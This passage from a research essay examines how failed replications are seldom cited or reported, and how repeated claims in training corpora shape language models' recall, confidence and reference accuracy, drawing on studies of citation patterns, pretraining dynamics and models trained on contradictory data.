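The citation gap has attracted more criticism than the 12% figure. The paper says that replicable papers "are cited 153 times less", which sounds like a ratio but means 153 fewer citations. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the phrase. Statistical Modeling's blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), which has the same title as the paper, corrects this misreading. The post also objects to sorting papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether a single replication reached statistical significance. A single replication can miss a real effect by chance.

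One reader of the post suspected that replicators choose famous but doubtful papers, which could create a link between citations and failure to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had tried to avoid this by using projects that selected experiments by journal and date. Another reader pointed out that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and more likely to attract attention. That could explain the gap without lax reviewing, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest as a possible cause.

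The gap may not exist in every field. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that it was small and not significant in psychology alone. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, found no association between replication results and later citations in the psychology project. Even if failed papers receive no more citations than others, the 12% figure means that most later authors do not mention the failure.

*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examines four cases in which a correction should have been easy to notice. In each, many laboratories jointly repeated a psychology experiment with at least 23 times as many participants as the original and found almost no effect. One case was *ego depletion*, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for the next task. The classic 1998 experiment had 67 participants and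 reported a very large effect. The 2016 replication had 2,141 participants.

Among papers that cited the 1998 experiment, the share using it to support the idea fell from 79% before the replication to 77% afterwards. In 2019, only 18% of the papers citing the experiment also cited the replication. The response was somewhat stronger for *facial feedback*, the idea that a person's expression affects their feelings. Supportive citations of the original study fell from 88% to 78% of the total, and the share of papers that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

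It can be reasonable to keep citing the original favourably. For example, the ego depletion replication used a modified, computer-based task, and some psychologists argued that the change mattered. But of 60 papers that cited both studies and still favoured the original, only 31 gave any argument for doing so.

Larger studies disagree about whether citations fall at all:

| Study | What it examined | Effect of a failed replication on citations |
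|---|---|---|
| Schafmeister (2021), *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* | 95 replications in psychology | Little evidence of any change |
| *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* | 98 psychology articles | 5–9% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Coupé and Reed (2022), *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* | 204 replicated economics studies | No evidence of a fall |
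| *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) | 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate | 14% fewer on average over 14 years |

The first two studies use the same psychology project, which published its results in 2015, so they are not independent confirmations. The 14% estimate comes from a different, larger set of failures, and the decline grew over time, so a short follow-up could have missed it. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* also reports that under 3% of papers citing an original cited the replication attempt. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found 12%, but they counted any acknowledgement of conflicting evidence, not just citations of one particular replication.

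Timing makes the imbalance worse, because papers published before a correction cannot mention it. Suppose that 20 papers a year cite a finding for ten years, and then a replication fails. Over the next ten years, 14% fewer papers cite the finding, and 12% of the citing papers mention the failure. After twenty years, 372 papers have cited the finding, and about 21 of them, or 6%, mention the failure. Even if every later paper had mentioned it, the share would be only 46%.

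### After a retraction

A retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, has a much larger effect. Coupé and Reed summarise two studies that compared retracted biomedical papers with similar papers that were not retracted. Retraction reduced yearly citations by 65% in one study and 69% in the other. However, several of the most cited retracted papers have received more citations since their retraction than before it.

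Part of the difference may be that a retraction is easier to notice. Hardwicke and colleagues point out that Zotero, a reference manager, warns users when a paper in its database has been retracted. They suggest a similar warning for replications, but deciding which replications are relevant to a paper takes scientific judgement.

Journals usually retract a paper only for misconduct or an error that invalidates its conclusions. Many weak findings involve neither, so only further research or published criticism can challenge them. In economics, even criticism in the same journal may not reduce a paper's citations. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer looked at replications that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020 as comments on its own papers. Other economists barely cited the comments, and the original papers lost no citations even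 when a comment identified substantial problems. The original authors had replied to 37 of the 56 comments, and in a survey, the two sides often still disagreed about whether the original contribution held up.

### What newspapers report

Newspapers favour new discoveries, which are often the least reliable results. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined 4,723 studies that linked a disease to a possible cause or biological marker. All had later gone into *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many studies on one question. The researchers searched a news archive for English-language newspaper articles about each study, then checked whether the meta-analysis agreed with the study.

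Newspapers covered 13.1% of the first studies on a question but only 2.4% of later ones. The difference came from subjects such as genetics. For risks that people can choose to avoid, such as smoking, newspapers covered first and later studies at similar rates. They also strongly preferred positive results, and covered none of the 174 first studies that found no significant effect.

Newspapers covered 53 first studies, and the meta-analyses failed to confirm 35 of them. Newspapers had published 234 articles about those 35. Only four articles reported a later study that found no effect and mentioned that it refuted the earlier claim.

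The contrast between 234 and four somewhat overstates how many refutations newspapers missed. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues also counted a finding as unconfirmed if the original effect was more than twice the meta-analysis estimate, so some of the 35 were exaggerated, not wrong. They also searched only the month after each study came out, so they would have missed a feature article that revisited the question years later. Still, the pattern matches their earlier work on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (2012), by Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, followed up the ten studies of the disorder that newspapers had covered most in the 1990s. Seven were the first on their question, and later research refuted or greatly weakened all seven.

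### When the challenge becomes famous

Occasionally a challenge receives more attention than the claim. In 1997 the economists Sachs and Warner published a paper on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow slowly. In 2006 Mehlum and colleagues re-examined the evidence and argued that resources hold back growth only where institutions are weak. Coupé and colleagues found that the 2006 paper had received 1,509 citations and the 1997 paper 502 over the same period. But Mehlum and colleagues also offered a new theory, which gave other economists another reason to cite them. Because they kept part of the original claim, many of those citations probably helped to spread it.

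Whether a challenge is cited less than the claim it disputes can depend on which texts one counts. By the end of 2019, the large replication that challenged ego depletion had 258 citations, while the 2014 study whose procedure it followed had 36. But the 1998 experiment, the best-known source of the idea, had 1,974.

Sustained publicity can reduce citations of research that fails to replicate. The psychologist John Bargh was a leading researcher on social priming, the idea that subtle cues can change how people behave. After a replication failed, Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate who had featured this research in a popular book, wrote to Bargh about his doubts. Many other priming results later failed to replicate. According to Replication Index's *Citation Counts in Psychological Science After the Bubble Burst* (2024), citations of Bargh's work have fallen 51% from their 2014 peak, compared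 with an average drop of 14% for failed replications. The larger drop followed years of public argument about the whole field.

### Which claims are most exposed

The claims most likely to gain undue weight are widely repeated, weakly supported and seldom challenged in print. Examples are the 80% figure for biodiversity on Indigenous land and the 40% figure for irrigated crops. A paper's own results do not depend on such background figures, so neither its authors nor its reviewers have much reason to check them. Ego depletion is not one of these claims, because a large corpus will probably contain hundreds of papers that discuss the failed replication.

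A lack of published criticism is only weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose critics publish challenges to 5% of false claims and 1% of true ones. The absence of a challenge then favours the claim by a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. If critics challenged 80% of false claims instead, the ratio would be 0.99 / 0.20, or about 5.

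## How repetition in training turns into recall and confidence

A training corpus may contain hundreds of texts that repeat a canonical claim and only a few that dispute it. Because pretraining minimises log loss, we can work out what a model should ideally predict after training on such a mixture.

### Why the most common answer wins

Suppose the words "The share of the world's crops grown with irrigation is" appear in 500 texts. In 490 of them the next word is A, and in the other 10 it is B. If the model gives A a probability of *p* and B the remaining 1 − *p*, its total loss on those 500 words is

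*L*(*p*) = −n_A ln *p* − n_B ln(1 − *p*)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of texts that continue with A and with B. A higher *p* reduces the loss on the A texts but increases it on the B texts. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

n_A / *p* = n_B / (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = n_A / (n_A + n_B)

For a fixed context, the ideal prediction gives each word a probability equal to the share of times it followed that context. A word that followed it 490 times out of 500 gets 490 / 500 = 0.98. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves this result for any number of possible continuations.

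| Probability the model gives to A | Average loss per text |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 0.999 | 0.139 |
| 0.02 | 3.834 |

The last row describes a model that gives B, the true claim, a probability of 98%. Its loss is 39 times the minimum, so further training on these texts would raise the probability it gives A. The formula also gives the same result whether the 490 texts are separate investigations or copies of one press release.

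No prediction can bring the average loss below 0.098, because the words before the gap don't show which texts will be the exceptions. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives the general limit as the entropy of the next word, which measures how unpredictable that word is.

This calculation is idealised. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) sets out the theory by grouping identical contexts, but almost every long passage in a real corpus is unique. A model uses the same weights for similar passages, though, so in effect it pools the counts from many differently worded sentences.

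The way a system picks its words can then hide the remaining uncertainty. If it always picks the most probable word, it will answer A every time, even if A has a probability of only 51%. Many systems instead sharpen the probabilities and then pick a word at random according to them. At a "temperature" of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns 98% into 99.96% and 60% into 69%. A user who keeps getting the same answer therefore can't tell how divided the training texts were.

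### Clues about the source

The calculation changes if the model can distinguish between kinds of text. Suppose 12 of the 500 texts are specialist reviews, of which 4 say A and 8 say B. Among the other 488 texts, 486 say A and 2 say B. A model that recognises reviews by their style can give A a probability of 33% in a review and 99.6% elsewhere. Its average loss falls from 0.098 to 0.041, so training favours a model that uses style in this way.

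This helps a user only if their question also contains the clue. A plain question does not look like the middle of a specialist review, so the answer will probably follow the other 488 texts. The clue also doesn't show which group is right, since the numbers would be the same if the 12 texts came from a conspiracy website.

Ordinary corpora don't label documents by source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, points out that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Developers could add labels, as researchers did in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) by putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the final 10%. The models learned faster, but tests with scrambled addresses, which carry no information about a site's reputation, suggested that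 the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

Labeling training text can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels did worse when a prompt was too short to reveal what kind of text it belonged to. This could matter for chatbots, because many of the questions people ask them are short.

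It is less clear whether models learn to trust some sources more than others. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes experiments in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li got better results by marking high-credibility text with a special token. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that models can develop this trust during training. But the named source made little difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

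### Learning and forgetting

The formula describes what perfect training would produce. To see how a model gets there, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of individual exposures. They had GPT-4 write passages about invented subjects, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining an early OLMo model from copies saved partway through, and inserted the passages among its usual training texts.

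At each training step, the program processes a *batch* of texts and then adjusts the model's weights once. In one condition, Chang and colleagues inserted the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, they inserted a different paraphrase each time, and in a third they inserted the passage only once. After every step, they checked the probability that the model gave to key phrases in test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from the passage, some were rewordings, and some combined facts from several sentences.

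Each exposure raised the probability almost immediately. The probability then fell while the model trained on other texts, but part of the gain remained, so the gains from repeated exposures added up. The gains were largest for sentences taken from the passage and smallest for those that combined facts. A model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion.

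Exact duplicates produced bigger gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of test, but the model also forgot them faster. After 2,000 steps, the two conditions were at a similar level. The remaining share of a gain shrank by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled. In a model trained on 500 billion tokens, the rate of forgetting for exact sentences was 0.25 after duplicates and 0.21 after paraphrases, and for combined facts it was 0.20 and 0.15. The pattern was weaker at 1.5 trillion tokens, where the model forgot reworded sentences at the same rate in both conditions and forgot combined facts faster after paraphrases.

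If exposures are too far apart, the model may lose all of the gain from one before the next. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models struggle with obscure facts however long they train. To see how much frequency could matter, suppose each exposure adds 1 unit to a claim's log probability, and 90% of the accumulated gain remains by the next exposure. The gain eventually settles at 9 units just before each new exposure. If another claim occurs a tenth as often, only 35% of its gain remains after each interval (0.9^10), and the gain settles at about 0.5 units. Ten times the exposures then produce about 17 times the lasting gain. These numbers are only illustrative, because real forgetting follows a different curve and gains must shrink as a probability approaches 1.

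The total number of texts therefore matters, as well as the proportion that support each answer. An ideal model would give A a probability of 98% whether the count was 490 to 10 or 49 to 1. A real model might learn the answer well from 500 texts but hardly learn it from 50.

A model may also start learning facts sooner when some appear more often than others. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. The models quickly learned general patterns, such as which answers were common, but then made no progress for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals. This delay was shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, but the models then learned more slowly about the people who appeared least.

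### How well frequency predicts recall

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested the link between frequency and recall in a model trained on ordinary text, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo. They asked it about 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. To estimate how often a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" occurred, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Paris and France. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was already 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens of training and was 0.93 after 1.7 trillion, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

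This high correlation is for groups of facts with similar counts. Individual facts are much harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. In English it was 108 documents, and the resulting predictions were right 82% of the time. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been almost as accurate. The best cut-off also varied by language, from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. In languages other than English, the model sometimes correctly recalled a fact that rarely occurred in that language, mostly because it had learned the more common English version.

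Counting documents that contain two names is also a crude way to count exposures. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia, using software to identify the person, place or thing that each phrase referred to, such as the Buffalo Bills for "the team". The best predictor of a correct answer was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, which worked better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. For a canonical claim, this suggests that the topic's fame matters less than how often writers connect the topic with the claim.

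Gottesman and colleagues also compared versions of a model saved at different points in training. Between one version and the next, the model both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. This may be partly because a model can only forget facts it has learned. Larger models did better on frequent facts, but size made little difference for facts found in fewer than 100 passages.

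### Copies, paraphrases and retellings

Writers usually put a famous claim in their own words when they explain it in a textbook, mention it in a blog post or use it to answer a question online. Several experiments suggest that a model learns more from these varied versions than from exact copies.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) further trained existing models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some training sets repeated one statement in two formats, while others contained 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and practical consequences. They then asked the models new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

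Models trained on repeated statements of a fact often recited it without answering the question. The share of answers that contained the fact was 26–28 percentage points higher than the share that used it correctly. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3–4 points. More repetition did not consistently help with the harder questions.

O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model twenty facts, one after another. At the end, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if all the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had all used varied examples. A further experiment showed that the difference came from the wording of the later facts. Repetitive training on new facts seems to have damaged the model's ability to use old ones, while varied examples of a fact did not make that fact more durable.

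Variety may help most when it includes the kinds of request that users make. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model trained on facts written only as statements never produced them correctly in a list. When researchers wrote 5% of the facts as various kinds of request, the model succeeded 38% of the time on other facts that appeared only as statements. When they reworded that 5% as more statements instead, it succeeded 0.3% of the time.

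*Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports a related result for models trained to find web pages. Training on a range of search queries for each page helped with new queries, but repeating the same queries did not. Repetition did help with the exact queries used in training. After 16 exposures to each of these, a 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked the right page first for 67.4% of them, compared with 64.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model after two exposures.

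Studies disagree about whether simple paraphrasing helps. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it raised recall of invented biographies from 9.7% to 96.6%, whereas Chang and colleagues found smaller immediate gains from paraphrases than from duplicates. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Lee, Huang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to batch size. Chang and colleagues used batches of about 4.2 million tokens, 85 times as large as Allen-Zhu and Li's batches of about 49,000 tokens (96 texts of 512 tokens each).

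In a small batch, a repeated document has a large influence on each weight update. The model can then fit the document's exact wording at the expense of more general learning, which is known as *overfitting*. Paraphrases make this less likely. Large batches also make it less likely because they contain more unrelated text, so paraphrases help less when batches are large.

Lee and colleagues repeatedly showed six documents to a 7-billion-parameter model during training. With batches of 64 texts, the model's performance on questions that required inference improved for about 20 exposures to the original documents and then collapsed. When training rotated through each original and nine paraphrases of it, performance kept improving for about 40 exposures. With batches of 256, repeating the originals alone worked almost as well as adding paraphrases on these questions, and slightly better on questions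 about stated facts. Paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion parameters but slightly harmed one with 1 billion.

The figure of 20 exposures is not a general limit. Lee and colleagues inserted their documents at every training step, while pretraining usually spreads copies of a web page across trillions of tokens. Pretraining also uses large batches, which may already provide most of the protection that paraphrases offer.

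Lee and colleagues found a much more consistent benefit from *auxiliary views*, which explain the same material in a different form. They had a language model turn 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports into blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions with answers. To test whether the results carried over to pretraining, they resumed training a 7-billion-parameter model with its original data and batches of 1,024 texts. Each version of the training material contained the same number of tokens about the documents.

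| Training material | Correct on stated facts | Correct on inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model that never trained on the originals answered more of these multiple-choice questions correctly than the others did, but it was worse at predicting exact phrases from the documents. It had therefore learned more of the content and less of the wording.

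The choice of model to write the auxiliary views made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried eleven versions of the writing model, and accuracy on stated facts ranged only from 38.5% to 40.5%. How well a writing model's texts worked for training correlated with the amount of text it produced (0.68), but had no clear relationship with its own knowledge of the subject. All of the writing models had the original document to work from, unlike many people who repeat a famous claim.

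Derivative texts often resemble auxiliary views, so they could teach a claim better than the same number of copies of the original paper. Repeating a finding in textbooks, lecture notes and online discussions trains a model to produce it in many settings. The effect may be weaker for a figure that most writers mention in a single sentence, such as the 40% for irrigated crops, because Lee and colleagues' auxiliary views explained whole documents. They also tested human-written views for only two documents.

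### Famous papers and accurate references

References are convenient for studying the effects of repetition in commercial models, whose training data are secret. A paper's citation count roughly indicates how often its title and authors appear in a corpus, and anyone can check the references a model produces.

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. To check that citations were a reasonable substitute for frequency in training data, they searched two open training corpora for paper titles together with the first author's name. Papers with few citations hardly appeared, and the average number of appearances generally rose with citations.

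The researchers measured each answer's error rate as the share of all names, true and generated, that were not on both author lists. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, after allowing for its field, age, title length and number of authors. The prompt did not let models say they didn't know, so a chatbot that can decline to answer may invent fewer authors.

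Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose the right author list from four options. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after correcting for guessing, which suggests it had learned something about papers whose authors it could not name without the options. It scored lower when a wrong option replaced one author with a real collaborator of the first author, so some of its success may have come from associating researchers with their subjects.

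When a model chooses the references itself, it tends to pick famous papers, and smaller models do this more. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The correct references had a median of 2,419 citations for a model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for a model from the same family with 405 billion.

Smith and colleagues scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance, and fitted this equation to the results of 16 models:

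score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the equation predicts a score of 0.25 on a topic with a thousand works and 0.57 on a topic with a million.

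The equation explains about 60% of the variation in scores. Model size accounts for more of that variation than topic frequency does, but large models still score low on some topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. A larger literature also gives a model more papers to choose from, so comparing topics doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

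Language models learn some parts of a reference more easily than others. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) checked 100 computer science references from GPT-4.1. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 described real papers with at least one error, and 17 were invented. For papers with more citations, the model got the title and first author right more often, but not the publication year. Writers often mention a paper's title or first author in ordinary prose, while the other details appear mainly in reference lists.

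Niimi also proposes that references start to become reliable when the cited paper has around 90 citations and are almost perfect from about 1,250. These thresholds are uncertain because the sample was small and half of the papers had at least 818 citations. Errors also occurred with highly cited papers. One reference listed the correct authors for a paper with 19,612 citations but gave it a title that seemed to mix those of several similar papers.

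### Confidence without evidence

In nearly all these studies of frequency, the most common answer was also the right one, so a model that learned it became more accurate. A model would presumably learn a false claim just as well if it were retold as often, because log loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true.

Consistency is a poor test of truth, because a model would also consistently repeat an error that was widely copied in its training data. However, a user could reasonably treat a reference that keeps changing as a warning sign. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly asked models for references, real papers came up again much more reliably than invented ones.

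Frequent claims are also harder to override with a prompt. Gottesman and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". The model did so most often when its training data had rarely connected the subject with the original answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found the same general tendency across 31 models, although it varied between model families and with the wording of the question. Correcting a claim in a prompt may therefore work least well for the most famous claims.

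Confidence doesn't require repetition. The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained began making confident predictions about people they had never encountered as soon as they started learning facts about people in the training data. A model can therefore give a confident answer whether it saw the claim thousands of times or never saw it.

A model can also learn that people make a claim without treating it as true. "Reports often say that irrigation produces 40% of crops" is accurate even if the figure is wrong. Training on either that sentence or "Irrigation produces 40% of crops" makes the model more likely to predict "40%". Which version it produces depends largely on the prompt. It tends to attribute the claim when asked what reports say and to assert it when asked how much food irrigation produces.

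A model can also retain a claim without producing it. O'Neill and colleagues studied facts that a model had learned from repeated statements but, after further training, could no longer use to answer any test question. The original statements had typically kept 69% of their initial gain in probability. A model's failure to state a claim is therefore weak evidence that it has lost the claim.

The most helpful answer about a doubtful figure would say that it is widely repeated and that the evidence for it is weak. Models can learn to give such answers from texts that make both points, but such texts may be very rare, as they are for the 80% biodiversity figure.

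## What a model learns when texts disagree

An ideal predictor gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the texts, whether or not the answer is true. A real model might favour the truth more than that, because it has a limited number of weights and true statements tend to fit together. For example, the correct rule for multiplication predicts the answers to millions of problems, while learning a careless mistake doesn't help predict any other answer. If training favours whatever explains the most text, a model could lean towards right answers even when wrong ones are just as common.

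### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea with mathematics, where a program can check every answer. The training text contained 5,000 generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov trained small models on this text from scratch, so earlier training could not influence the result.

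In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15, but a slip in the last step might give 2*x* + 11. In another version, the errors were coherent, because every problem of a given type used the same false rule. One such rule, *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, gives 2*x* + 5 for the same problem.

Krestnikov measured how much probability each model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones:

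share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

The sum includes every wrong solution that the generator could have written for that problem. There were 12 on average when errors were random, but only one when they followed a coherent rule. Each problem occurs once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%, which is the null score and indicates no preference either way.

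| Parameters | Share for correct solutions, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share for correct solutions, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, 9 points more than their frequency would predict. No model favoured the correct solutions when the errors were coherent. The models' scores in that case were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

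Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so their low scores against random errors don't mean that they preferred mistakes. Even on a related corpus with no false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave correct solutions only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million. A second corpus of contradictory solutions, from a different generator, gave nearly the same result as the first at 86 million parameters (59.4%), and there the advantage was already visible at 12 million.

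### A preference or a split vote

The table also gives *pair accuracy*, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution. This common measure makes the preference for truth look much larger than it is.

Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but can't predict which of ten possible mistakes a problem will contain. It gives 50% probability to the correct solution and 5% to each mistake. The correct solution's share of the probability is 50%, so the model has no preference for the truth. But the correct solution is ten times as likely as any single mistake, so pair accuracy is 100%. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy was 37.4 points above chance and share was 9.0 points above chance, so pair accuracy overstated the effect about fourfold.

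For a user, though, the way probability is split among wrong answers can matter more than the preference. A system that always picks the most probable continuation can reach the right answer simply because the wrong ones divide their probability. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve 500 problems this way, the model trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and the one trained with coherent errors got 35.5%. Even at 12 million parameters, where the share showed no sign of a preference on this corpus, the models got 46.7% and 31.7% right, respectively.

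### Two failed tests and an exception

Krestnikov had expected to show that training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress. One rule covers all the correct solutions, but a model has to memorise random errors one at a time. A coherent false rule is as compact as the true one, which would explain why it did equally well. Two experiments designed to confirm this explanation failed to do so.

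In one experiment, the generator chose at random among several false rules for each problem. Using two false rules instead of one raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, and an earlier version of the paper treated this increase as its main evidence. But the second rule had only split the wrong answers, and the correct answer's share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

The other experiment lengthened a single false rule, which added a wrong amount from a fixed table to the first product in a calculation. A longer table gives a model more to store, so the compression theory predicts a stronger preference for the truth. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one wrong solution in the corpus rose from 55.6% with one table entry to 71.8% with 64. But its share against every wrong solution the table could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The model had not learned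 which entry applied to which problem, so it spread probability over many entries. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference grows with the complexity of the false rule.

The table with a single entry is also an exception to the main result. It amounts to one coherent rule, always adding the same wrong amount, yet models of every size favoured the correct solution, with shares from 55.6% to 63.0%. This rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov reports no tested explanation, so it is unclear which coherent errors models would favour as often as the correct solution.

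Another experiment suggests that the predictability of mistakes matters. Krestnikov kept the set of possible mistakes the same but changed how the generator chose among them. When the choice was random, the correct share was 54.9% in a model with 474 million parameters. When the choice depended on one visible digit, which the model could learn to use, the share fell to 43.4%. The pattern held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. However, the correct solution was still more probable than the particular mistake in the corpus, and the lower share might reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false system.

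The frequency of coherent errors also mattered. When they made up 60% of the solutions, the models assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80%, this rose to 90%.

### Copied mistakes keep one form

Independent mistakes about a fact differ from one another, much like Krestnikov's random errors, but a copied mistake is the same each time, so it can be predicted from the question as reliably as an error that follows a coherent rule. If this comparison holds, training won't filter out a widely copied error, and the correct answer also loses the advantage it has when wrong answers are divided among many alternatives.

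The second effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a fraction *t* of the texts give the right figure, and that a fraction *q* of the wrong texts all copy the same wrong figure. The copied figure becomes the most common answer when

*q*(1 − *t*) > *t*, or *q* > *t* / (1 − *t*)

If 40% of the texts are right, the copied wrong figure must appear in more than two-thirds of the wrong texts to outnumber the correct one. If 20% are right, it must appear in more than a quarter. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's physics example, the most popular misprint made up 40% of all misprints. With that much copying, a wrong figure would outnumber the correct one once fewer than about 28% of the texts were right.

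A single story can contain some errors that most texts repeat and others that vary from text to text. In most versions of the neural-network tank story, the program learned an irrelevant feature of the photographs, but the feature differs between versions. A model trained on them would probably assign a high probability to the core of the story and a much lower one to any particular feature.

Krestnikov's results come from mathematical corpora, so applying them to such cases in natural text is an inference. A false rule in algebra produces thousands of different wrong answers, whereas a copied figure answers only one question. The truth also has more support in mathematics, because correct steps recur across many problems, while few other sentences in a corpus would change if irrigation produced 30% of the world's crops instead of 40%. These differences suggest that a model would learn a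 copied figure even more readily than a false rule, but nobody has measured this.

Krestnikov's only test on natural text used 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. A program replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and mixed the altered paragraphs with the originals in equal numbers. Models with up to 86 million parameters favoured the original in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs. Training showed no sign of filtering out the consistent substitution. The same test with random substitutions can't be interpreted, because each paragraph had far too many possible wrong versions.

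*Layer of Truth* describes an experiment that more closely resembles the copying of a claim. The researchers continued pretraining four existing models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements of 52 well-known facts. Each fact had one false alternative, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. The statements appeared in the styles of news, encyclopedias, forums, academic writing and social media.

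When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more the rate passed 55%, with a peak of about 64%. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly stable, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The rate of false answers was always lower than the share of false statements, partly because some answers were unclear and probably also because the original pretraining had already taught the models the true versions. Pretraining often doesn't counter a canonical claim in this way, because many models' training data will contain the claim far more often than any correction.

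### Formal style and agreement with the majority

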